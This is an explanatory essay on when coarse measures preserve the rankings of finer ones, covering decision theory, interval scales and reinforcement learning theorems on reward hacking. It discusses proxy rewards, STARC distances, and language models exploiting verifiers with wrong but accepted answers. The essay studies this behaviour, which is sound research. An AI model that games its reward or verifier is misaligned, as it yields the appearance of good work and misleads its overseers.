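# When coarse summary measures of outcomes preserve the ranking given by finer ones

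## Outcomes, plans and what it means to preserve a ranking

A coarse summary measure gives the same value to outcomes that a more detailed measure distinguishes. For example, an exam marked only "passed" or "failed" can give the same result to a candidate with 51 points and a candidate with 98. People use such measures because they are cheap to collect and easy to state, and often they do no harm. But when people use them to choose between courses of action, it matters whether the coarse measure leads to the same choice as the detailed one or reverses it.

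An *outcome* is one fully described way things can turn out. A *plan* is anything somebody can choose that leads to outcomes with certain probabilities, such as a bet, a medical treatment or the program that runs a robot. The *fine measure* values outcomes in detail, and we treat its ranking of plans as correct. A *coarse measure* puts outcomes into groups, called *lumps*, and gives every outcome in a lump the same value. A *reversal* is a pair of plans that the two measures rank in strictly opposite ways.

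The usual score for a plan is its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability under the plan. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) gives the example of someone with an appointment to keep. If they walk, they arrive a little late whatever happens, which is worth −1. If they take the bus, they arrive early in light traffic, which is worth 1, and very late in heavy traffic, which is worth −2. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for walking.

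Suppose the traveller records only "on time" (1) or "late" (0). At even odds of heavy traffic, the bus still wins, by 0.5 to 0. When the chance of heavy traffic is four in five, the bus falls to −1.4 on the fine values, which is worse than walking, but it still wins on the punctuality record, by 0.2 to 0. The two rankings differ because the record scores both "a little late" and "very late" as 0, and only the bus risks being very late.

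Everyone has to lump some outcomes together. Bradley points out that any decision problem can be described in more or less detail. A sparse description may leave out something the decision depends on, but adding too much detail takes more time and effort than the decision deserves.

### The running example

Four outcomes have fine values of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The coarse measure puts 0 and 4 in a lower lump, which scores 0, and puts 6 and 10 in an upper lump, which scores 1.

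| Plan | Fine measure | Coarse measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | 0 | 0 |
| 4 for sure | 4 | 0 |
| 6 for sure | 6 | 1 |
| 10 for sure | 10 | 1 |
| Coin flip between 4 and 10 | 7 | 0.5 |

Among the four sure outcomes, the coarse measure never ranks a worse one above a better one, though it doesn't separate 6 from 10 or 0 from 4. It does misrank the coin flip against a sure 6. The coin flip has the higher fine value (7 versus 6) but the lower coarse value (0.5 versus 1).

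This happens because the coin flip always lands on the better outcome in whichever lump it reaches, while the sure 6 is the worse outcome in the upper lump. The coarse measure leaves out the *mix inside a lump*, which is how likely each outcome in the lump is, given the plan and given that the lump is reached. So a coarse measure can order all the outcomes acceptably and still misorder the plans that lead to them.

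### Why averages need an interval scale

Expected values are averages, which are meaningful only if the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which relabellings preserve their information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. An interval scale also records the relative sizes of the gaps, so it allows only relabellings of the form x′ = ax + b with a positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any order-preserving relabelling leaves the same case at the median, but only a linear one is guaranteed to give the new mean when applied to the old one.

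The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two gambles, one with even odds of outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and the other with even odds of outcomes labelled 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles. If the labels show only which outcomes are better or worse, neither ranking of the gambles is meaningful.

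Researchers have long disagreed about how strictly to apply Stevens's principle. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes it as using only statistics that stay the same under all equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between successive scale points are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected that designers of statistical software had adopted his scheme while ignoring the criticisms it had faced from the start. This dispute is mostly about which calculations data analysts may run. It does not justify ranking gambles by averaging ordinal labels, because the ranking can reverse under a different, equally legitimate choice of labels.

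A pass-or-fail measure ranks plans by their probability of passing, whatever numbers stand for "pass" and "fail", because any order-preserving relabelling of 0 and 1 is linear. With three or more categories, the spacing between the numbers can change the ranking.

The standard way to get interval-scale values, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to derive them from choices between gambles. In the running example, a value of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the chooser is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. These values already reflect the chooser's caution, so caution is not a further reason to take the sure 6. It would be a reason if the numbers were dollars. Most people, according to *Preferences and Utility*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations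 of Computational Agents*, would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss between nothing and two million.

In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people choose in a way that doesn't maximize expected value, whatever values are assigned to the outcomes. Ranking plans by the expected value of a fine measure therefore relies on an assumption about the right ranking, and not everyone's considered preferences fit it.

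### Five grades of preservation

"The coarse measure preserves the ranking" can mean at least five things, and proving one may do little to establish or rule out the others. Whether each holds depends on which plans are available.

1. Identical order on all plans. The two measures agree on every pair of plans, ties included.
2. No reversal. The measures never rank two plans in strictly opposite ways, but either one may have a tie where the other has a strict preference.
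3. Simplification. There is no reversal, every tie on the fine measure stays a tie, and at least one strict preference turns into a tie.
4. Same best plan. Any plan that comes top on the coarse measure also comes top on the fine one.
5. Bounded loss. Choosing by the coarse measure costs at most some stated amount of fine value, compared with the best available plan.

The formal definitions of no reversal and simplification come from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which defines them for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The paper calls a pair of measures with a reversal "hackable".

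A measure that lumps outcomes together can rank plans in exactly the same order as a finer measure if the available plans all have the same mix of outcomes inside each lump. Suppose every plan that reaches the lower lump gives 0 or 4 at even odds, and every plan that reaches the upper lump gives 6 or 10 at even odds. The lumps are then worth 2 and 8 on average, and the coarse measure ranks all such plans correctly. The order can't be identical if someone can choose between a sure 6 and a sure 10, because the coarse measure treats them as equal.

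The coarse measure is a simplification on the sure outcomes of the running example, but not once we include a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble and the sure 6 both have a fine value of 6, but the gamble has a coarse value of 0.6 and the sure 6 has a coarse value of 1. The coarse measure therefore breaks a tie, which is not a reversal but still means that it is not a simplification.

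A coarse measure can also lead to bad choices without reversing any ranking. A constant measure, for example, gives every outcome the same score, so someone who chooses by it may pick the worst plan available. Skalse and colleagues call such a measure trivial and set it aside. A measure can also identify the best plan but rank the others wrongly. Suppose the plans are a sure 10, the coin flip between 4 and 10, and a gamble with a 60% chance of 6 and otherwise 0. The sure 10 comes first on both measures, but the coin flip beats the gamble by 7 to 3.6 on the fine measure and loses by 0.5 to 0.6 on the coarse one.

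Choosing a plan by the coarse measure loses at most 4 in expected fine value, whatever the set of plans. The coarse scores 0 and 1 can be relabeled as 2 and 8, a linear change that preserves the coarse ranking of plans. Every outcome's coarse score is then exactly 2 away from its fine value, so each plan's expected coarse score is within 2 of its expected fine value. The chosen plan may be overrated by up to 2 and the best plan underrated by up to 2, which together give the bound of 4. The loss comes close to this bound when one plan gives a certain 4 and the other gives a 1% chance of 6 and otherwise 0. With the original labels, the coarse measure ranks the second plan higher, 0.01 to 0, but its expected fine value is 0.06, compared with 4 for the first. Because the bound is known in advance, one can judge whether a loss of nearly 4 on a ten-point scale is tolerable for a given application.

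### Decisions that take many steps

Much of the theory concerns choices made over time, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of a set of states and an agent takes one of a set of actions. The state and action determine a numerical reward and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, for every state. One run through the process yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and its return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a policy is its expected return. In the terms used so far, a run is an outcome, its return is the fine value, and a policy is a plan.

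Coarseness can enter this model at several points, one of which is the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a *proxy reward* instead. Skalse and colleagues give a case with the same structure as the running example. The true reward along a line is a smooth bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that roughly follows it. An agent at a middle point can stay put or take a gamble that moves it to one of two other points with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected true reward, but the proxy ranks staying above it.

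A designer can also apply a threshold to the whole return, counting a run as a success if its return exceeds some number and as a failure otherwise. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this as common practice. In the running example, a threshold of 5 turns the fine values into the coarse ones.

The designer can also group similar states together, which is called *state abstraction*. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) groups states that differ by no more than ε on a chosen quantity, such as the return obtainable after each action. Applying the best policy for the smaller problem to the original loses at most 2εη, where η depends on the kind of similarity and grows as γ approaches 1. There is no loss when ε is zero. This bounded-loss result does not establish how the policies below the best one compare.

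Skalse and colleagues argue that designers should make the stricter demand that there be no reversals. Training moves through a series of candidate policies and may never reach the best one, so a reversal anywhere along the way could do damage. They also admit that this standard is arguably too strict, because a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward counts as evidence of a reversal even if training on the proxy would rarely find it. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

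One repair is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies whether planning with an inaccurate model of how the world responds to an agent's actions reverses the ranking of policies. Its relaxed definition counts a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds a tolerance under both the true model and the inaccurate one. For proxy rewards, Skalse and colleagues suggest looking only at the gap in true reward. Under that version, a tolerance of 1 would ignore the reversal involving the coin flip in the running example but would still count the one in which the long shot beat a sure 4.

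A looser standard requires only a single comparison, not a preserved ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and co-authors, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly object to theory that measures everything against the optimum, because falling short of the best is not the same as doing harm. Their threshold for harm is the baseline value, which is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose someone ends up with 6 when 10 was available, a loss of 4 in the sense of the bound above. The choice left them better off if doing nothing would have given 3, but did harm if doing nothing would have given 8,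 so a bound on loss is not enough to tell whether a choice did harm.

### What different fields lump together

Decision theorists group states of the world or consequences, and ask when the coarser description of a problem leads to the same choice. Reinforcement learning researchers group rewards, returns or states, as above; their best-known result is an impossibility proof for proxy rewards when every policy is available. Welfare economists group people. A poverty rate treats everyone below the line alike, whether they are a dollar short or destitute, and economists test such comparisons with first-order dominance, which holds when one distribution has at least as large a share above every cutoff as another. Happiness surveys reduce people's range of feeling to a few answer categories, usually ordinal ones, so the problem with averages applies fully there too. Tests of language models that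 mark each answer right or wrong often score "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake.

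## Proofs about reward functions: all plans and limited sets of plans

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms ranks those gambles by the expected value of some numerical measure of their outcomes. Any two measures whose expected values rank all gambles the same way differ only in unit and zero point, so the values form an interval scale.

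The proof of uniqueness compares each outcome with a gamble between the worst and best outcomes. Any outcome x in between is exactly as good as some gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, so its fine value is u(x) = u(worst) + p × [u(best) − u(worst)]. A second measure v that ranks all gambles the same way must also give x and this gamble equal values, so v(x) = v(worst) + p × [v(best) − v(worst)], with the same p. The two measures can therefore differ only in their starting point and scale.

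In the running example, the outcome worth 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 40% of the way up. The coarse measure puts it at the bottom, so it can't rank all gambles exactly as the fine measure does. It also reverses some pairs, such as the coin flip and the sure 6, for a reason that applies beyond this example.

### Why lumping unequal outcomes causes a reversal

Suppose x and y share a lump, y is better than x, and some outcome z has a higher coarse value than either. Compare getting y for sure with a gamble that gives z with a small probability ε and x otherwise. Since x and y tie on the coarse measure, the gamble ranks higher on that measure for any ε above zero. On the fine measure, the gamble is worth u(x) + ε[u(z) − u(x)]. If z is better than x, this is less than u(y) whenever ε is less than [u(y) − u(x)] / [u(z) − u(x)]. If z is no better than x, it is less than u(y) for every ε.

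With x = 0, y = 4 and z = 6, that threshold is two thirds. Any gamble that gives 6 with probability less than two thirds and 0 otherwise is worse than a sure 4 but scores higher on the coarse measure.

If the lump has the highest coarse value, there is no such z, but the reverse argument works with an outcome z that has a lower coarse value. The choice is then between x for sure and a gamble that gives z with probability ε and y otherwise. The coarse measure ranks the sure x higher because only the gamble can give z, but the fine measure ranks the gamble higher when ε is small enough. For example, a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0 is worth 9 on the fine measure, against 6 for a sure 6, but on the coarse measure the gamble is worth 0.9 and the sure 6 is worth 1.

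If no outcome scores higher or lower than the outcomes lumped together, the coarse measure is constant. So when every gamble is available, a coarse measure that isn't constant will reverse the finer measure's ranking of some pair of gambles if it lumps together outcomes that aren't equally good.

The same argument works with the two measures swapped. If the coarse measure gives different values to two outcomes that the fine measure ranks equally, there is also a reversal, unless the fine measure is constant. The argument also applies when x, y and z are gambles, since a gamble over gambles is itself a gamble. Two non-constant measures without reversals must therefore tie exactly the same gambles. This means they rank all gambles identically, and by the uniqueness theorem they differ only in unit and zero point. For example, a pass-or-fail measure avoids reversals over all gambles only if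 the fine measure also has just two values.

The proof requires only that the set of plans include three outcomes and a gamble with the right small probability, so it applies unless such gambles are removed from the set.

### Policies that can randomize

Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where the plans are policies and the measures are reward functions. They call two rewards *unhackable* if no two policies in the set under study form a reversal, and *equivalent* if they order all those policies identically. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is constant. The remaining question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

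The proofs rely on *visit counts*. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. To get the policy's value, multiply each reward by the matching visit count and add up the results. Visit counts therefore work much like probabilities. They add up to the same total, 1/(1 − γ), for every policy, and a policy that spends a tenth of its discounted time in a state is valued like a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of that state.

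The argument is simplest if policies can have memory. Such a policy can toss a coin once at the start and then follow whichever of two simpler policies the coin selects. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. Some policy must then be best on both, since otherwise the two rewards would rank the best policy for one and the best policy for the other in opposite orders. Similarly, some policy is worst on both.

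We can again use a biased coin to choose between the worst policy and the best one. For any policy π, some probability α of choosing the best policy makes the coin toss exactly as good as π on the first reward, and some probability β does so on the second. If α and β differ, a probability halfway between them gives a policy that is better than π on one reward and worse on the other, which is a reversal. So without reversals, α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent.

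Most reinforcement learning theory deals with *stationary* policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, and the argument fails for these policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move left or right in a hallway. If the agent could toss one coin at the start to choose between "always left" and "always right", it would keep moving in the chosen direction. Under a stationary policy, it can only toss a new coin at each step, so it wanders.

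Their Theorem 1 reaches the same conclusion without the single coin toss. It applies to any policy set that contains an *open* set, meaning a group of policies in which any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the group. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must be equivalent if neither is constant. A simplification is a special kind of unhackable pair, so the only possible simplification there is a constant reward. The theorem holds for every environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever the rules for moving between states.

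The proof has three steps:

1. Nudging the action probabilities in every direction also nudges the visit counts in every direction that visit counts can move. The policies in the open set therefore fill a small ball in the space of visit counts.
2. Through the center of that ball, each reward has a flat surface of visit counts that it values equally. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them lies a wedge of visit counts that are better than the center on one reward and worse on the other. Part of the wedge lies inside the ball, so some policies in the set form a reversal. The surfaces must therefore coincide.
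3. Because value is a weighted sum of visit counts, surfaces of equal value are parallel everywhere. The two rewards then have the same ties on the whole policy set, and with no reversals this makes the orders identical.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the theorem from a more general one about slopes. If a small change to any policy raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversal. Avoiding reversals therefore requires the two slopes to point the same way at every policy, and the paper proves that the two orders are then identical.

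The result still holds under two restrictions that Skalse and colleagues considered for excluding policies that no decent learning algorithm would produce. One keeps only policies whose value is within ε of the best, and the other keeps only policies that are nearly deterministic, for example those that take some favored action at least 99% of the time in every state. The result holds because both sets still contain open sets. For example, a policy that takes its favored action 99.5% of the time can change its action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay above 99%.

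However, the theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists and doesn't show how large it is. If "near-optimal" means within ε of the best on the true reward, every reversal among those policies loses at most ε of true reward. But a designer can usually check only the proxy, and near-optimality on the proxy doesn't limit the loss in this way. In the running example, a sure 6 has the top coarse score of 1. A gamble with a 99% chance of 10, and otherwise 0, scores 0.99, but its expected value is 3.9 higher.

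The theorem also explains why the step function from the previous section failed as a stand-in for a bell-shaped true reward, and why changing the steps wouldn't have helped. The step function gives the same reward for staying at one point on a step as for moving to the next point on that step, while the bell curve gives different rewards. The two reward functions are therefore not equivalent, so a reversal exists for any choice of step heights and widths, as long as the agent may randomize.

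### Finite sets of policies

The result is different for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-constant reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The deterministic policies, which never randomize, form a finite set when a problem has finitely many states and actions.

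We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. At some point along the way, a strict preference becomes a tie for the first time, before any pair has been reversed. The reward at that point satisfies the theorem, provided that the path avoids constant rewards.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found a gap in the last condition. With only two policies, the first pair to tie is the only pair, so the reward at that moment is constant. The same happens with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one line, because every difference in value is then a multiple of the same number, and all the policies tie at once. The corrected theorem requires at least three policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. The paper describes the correction as minor, and most sets of interest meet the condition.

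A simplification is harder to find, because it must also keep every tie in the true reward. Theorem 3 gives the exact condition in terms of two numbers. The first is the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the available policies differ. The second is the number of independent directions in which visit counts differ between policies with equal true value. A non-constant simplification exists exactly when the second number is smaller than the first by at least two. Keeping the ties limits how the reward can change. One of the remaining directions only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, which simplifies nothing, so there must be at least one more. Simplification therefore tends to fail when many policies with very different behavior are equally good.

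If no two policies tie, the second count is zero. Skalse and colleagues conclude that any set of two or more policies with distinct values has a non-constant simplification. The two-policy case is again an exception, because merging the only pair leaves a constant.

They illustrate these results with a world with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1". The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and always switch. They found by computer search that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies.

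The visit counts explain why. For any reward, twice the value of "always go to 0" plus twice the value of "always go to 1" equals three times the value of "stay put" plus the value of "always switch". So no reward can, for example, rank both "always go" policies above both of the others. The equation also implies that if any three policies tie, the fourth ties with them.

Suppose staying in state 0 earns 0, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3, moving from 1 to 0 earns 2, and staying in state 1 earns 1.2. Rounding the 1.2 down to 1 gives these values:

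| Policy | Value with 1.2 | Value with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1.2 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Always switch | 5 | 5 |

The rounded reward is a simplification on these four policies because it ties the bottom two and keeps the rest of the ranking unchanged. Another reward could tie the top two instead, but none can tie only the middle two, since the equation would then force "always go to 0" to rank above them.

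The simplification no longer preserves the ranking once policies can be random. A policy that decides at random at the start either to always switch (1% chance) or to always go to 0 (99% chance) is worth 1.04 on either reward. "Stay put" is worth 1 on the rounded reward and 1.2 on the original, so the random policy ranks above it on the rounded reward and below it on the original. This is the same argument as the lumping proof, with policies in place of outcomes.

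Infinite sets without an open subset fall between finite sets and open sets, and on such sets a coarse measure may or may not preserve the finer ranking. Skalse and colleagues give an example of each case, and the running example can reproduce both. If the plans are a sure 6 and every gamble between 0 and 4, the coarse measure is a simplification, because it scores all those gambles as 0 and the sure 6 as 1. If gambles between 0 and 6 are also available, the coarse measure reverses some of the finer ranking.

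Even where simplifications exist, a simple reward doesn't identify the detailed one it simplifies. Two detailed rewards that share a simplification may well rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so two people who accept the same simple objective can still disagree about which policies are better. Two simplifications of the same detailed reward can never conflict in this way.

### The cleaning robot

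A finite set of plans can easily change from safe to unsafe, as in the example of a household robot. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Skalse and colleagues simplify this reward either by ignoring differences between rooms or by leaving rooms out.

A proxy that gives 1 for each room just counts rooms. If the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, this proxy causes no reversal, because any two rooms are together worth at least 2.5, no single room is worth more than 2, and all three are worth more than any two. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, but their true reward is only 2.5. The ranking reverses whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the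 kitchen ties with the other two rooms in true reward and the proxy breaks the tie, so it is unhackable but not a simplification.

Leaving out rooms works similarly. If every room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic causes a reversal, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth 2. Rewarding the bedroom as well avoids any reversal.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a proxy can leave out details as long as together they matter less than any single detail that remains, but this isn't reliable. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either remaining room, but the attic and kitchen together are worth 1.8, more than the bedroom, and the proxy ranks them the other way around. The omitted details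 together need to be worth less than the gaps between the combinations that the proxy separates. In an appendix, they acknowledge that they found no simple rule for this environment and that one has to check for pairs of room sets that the true reward and the proxy rank in opposite orders.

The safe case also relies on the robot making a single choice. Suppose the robot works for ten days, and the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. Cleaning the kitchen every day gives a true reward of 20 and a room count of 10. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom once gives a true reward of 11.5 and a room count of 11. The room count reverses the true ranking even though the robot never randomizes, because repetition has the same effect here as a lottery. A designer who has checked a simple reward on single choices therefore has to check it again when choices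 accumulate.

### What follows for narrow tasks

Designers often want a reward for one narrow task, such as washing dishes, without writing down everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a reward can't be guaranteed to be safe from hacking. If it is a proxy for a true reward that includes our broad values, the pair is always hackable when the agent can choose any stochastic policy. A reward function must then either encode broad values, which may be intractable, or risk being hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. They also list alternatives to maximizing a reward, such as imitating people or optimizing within constraints.

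The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because its strict, symmetric definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would rarely find. Simple behavior of that kind is still a concern, because an agent may come across it early in training. Designers would then see good results and trust the proxy, and further training on it would make the results worse. The paper proposes weighting reversals by the probability that training encounters them, or counting how many policies the proxy misorders, but leaves both to later work. Its results also assume finitely many states and actions.

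Another problem is that hackability can't distinguish a carefully chosen narrow objective from a reckless one when every stochastic policy is available. Under the theorem, a reward that differs from the true reward by one part in a billion is hackable unless the two are equivalent, and so is a reward that is the exact opposite of the true one.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that optimizing an AI system unavoidably causes distortion when the evaluation covers fewer dimensions of quality than the true objective has. The paper builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, that people paid on measured performance shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. It also derives that the evaluated share of quality falls toward zero as an agent gains more tools. This second result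 assumes that every combination of tools adds dimensions of quality, while the work put into evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. If many combinations add no new dimensions, the decline would be slower.

### Distances between reward functions

A natural repair is to ask how different two rewards are, and how much a reversal can cost. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from an exact description of equivalent rewards, which Skalse and Abate had proved earlier. Two rewards order all policies identically if and only if one can turn one into the other by three kinds of change:

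- Multiplying the reward by a positive constant.
- *Potential shaping*, which picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ(first state), which no policy can influence.
- Redistributing reward among the states that may follow an action, so that the average for that action stays the same.

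For decisions that take many steps, this is the counterpart of the freedom to choose a unit and a zero point. With shaping, for example, designers can reward progress toward a goal without changing the ranking of any two policies.

It also shows why an ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a misleading guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward in a list by a thousand moves the list far from the original but leaves the ranking unchanged. A list of tiny rewards is close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

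STARC distances avoid both problems. Computing one involves replacing each reward with a standard representative that has no shaping or redistribution left in it, dividing by its size, and measuring how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically. For other pairs, proven upper and lower bounds relate the distance to the worst-case loss of true value. Let d be the distance and let the range be the gap in true value between the best and the worst policy. If the proxy ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then moving from A to B loses at most U × range × d of true value, where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. For some such pair of policies, the move loses at least L × range × d, where L is another constant.

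The upper bound covers every comparison between policies, so it still applies when training stops short of the best policy. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, some change of policy that looks acceptable on the proxy loses a lot of true reward. EPIC, an earlier distance that Gleave et al. introduced in 2020, has a weaker guarantee. Its bound on the loss depends on the overall size of the true rewards instead of the range between the best and worst policies. The rewards can be huge when that range is small, and then even the largest possible loss satisfies the bound.

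Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested how well different distances track the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with the loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for a later distance called DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same measure of length. A different measure of length raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. These tests measured the loss only for the best policies of each reward, so they provide little evidence about reversals further down the ranking.

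In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimates put five rewards in the expected order, but a shaped copy of the true reward came out at about 0.9 when its distance should have been 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward came out at about 1.7. Estimates this noisy can help in choosing between candidate proxies, but they can't show that any one is safe.

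In practice, measuring the distance to the true reward also requires having the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances mainly for offline evaluation on data sets that contain the true rewards, where they remove the need to train a policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a newer distance for data that cover few of the possible moves between states. Its guarantee limits the loss from following the proxy's best policy but doesn't extend to other comparisons.

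### Weaker definitions

Later work also relaxes the definition of hackability. One way, mentioned in the previous section, is to count a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds a tolerance on both measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a guarantee of this kind with a short argument that also works for coarse measures. If two measures never differ by more than B on any plan, the two gaps in a reversal add up to at most 2B, so they can't both exceed B.

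With the coarse scores relabeled as 2 and 8, as before, no reversal in the running example has a gap of more than 2 between the options on both measures. The gap can be exactly 2 on both. A one-in-three chance of 6, and otherwise 0, averages 2 less than a sure 4 on the fine measure and 2 more on the relabeled coarse one.

The tolerance needed depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so policy values range from 0 to 100. If a proxy reward is within 0.01 of the truth at every step, policy values are off by at most 1, and no reversal exceeds 1 on both rewards. Errors in the agent's model of the world can cause much larger reversals, because they compound over time, while reward errors only add up. If the model misstates the probabilities of what happens next by up to 0.01, the paper's formula allows reversals of almost 50 in both the true values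 and the model's values, and the paper constructs a case that reaches this limit.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) looks for reversals only among the policies that training passes through, which is close to what Skalse and colleagues had asked for. It studies language models trained with a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. The proxy is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and the true reward is the share that are both accepted and correct. The difference between the two is the share of "hacked" answers, which are wrong but accepted.

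The paper proves that a reversal occurs during training exactly when, at some moment, a rising hacked share of accepted answers removes more correct answers than rising acceptance adds. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% of all answers. If the hacked share rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers still increase, from 45% to 48%, so growing exploitation of the verifier is not enough for a reversal. If the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall to 42%, and the policies before and after form a reversal. The result covers only the policies that training passes through in the paper's model.

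A third group of papers replaces the full ranking with a comparison against a known policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability far too restrictive because no realistic proxy meets it. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in ordinary behavior, as average speed does with commuting time among human drivers. They therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some *base policy* visits. They call such a proxy hackable if optimizing it gives less true reward than the base policy does. The proxy may be badly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches. The requirement also excludes proxies such as the negative of the true reward, which does harm when optimized but was never a reasonable proxy.

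In the running example, whether the coarse measure is hackable in this sense depends on which plans are available. Suppose the base plan gives each of the four outcomes with equal probability. Its fine value is 5, and the correlation between the coarse and fine values is about 0.83. If a sure 6 or a sure 10 is available, optimizing the coarse measure gives at least 6, so the measure isn't hackable, despite all its reversals. If the only alternative to the base plan is a 60% chance of 6 and otherwise 0, that gamble scores higher on the coarse measure, 0.6 to 0.5, but its fine value is only 3.6, so the measure is hackable despite the high correlation.

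Laidlaw and colleagues add the protection by penalizing the agent for moving away from the base policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. The penalty should depend on how much the two policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there. Developers training language models currently penalize only differences in the choice of action, but small differences in those choices can lead to very different states. The guarantee requires the agent to stay fairly close to behavior that people already know.

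Two other papers build on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected proxy isn't hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate sufficiently with the true reward, so that the result depends less on any one proxy's flaws.

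Marklund and colleagues object that a single reference policy provides no scale for measuring harm. A policy that falls just short of the reference counts the same as one that ruins everything, and if the reference is very good, falling short of it may do no harm. They add a second point, the *orthogonal value*, to the baseline value, which is their threshold for harm. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to what people want, such as a world whose state is drawn at random at every step. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

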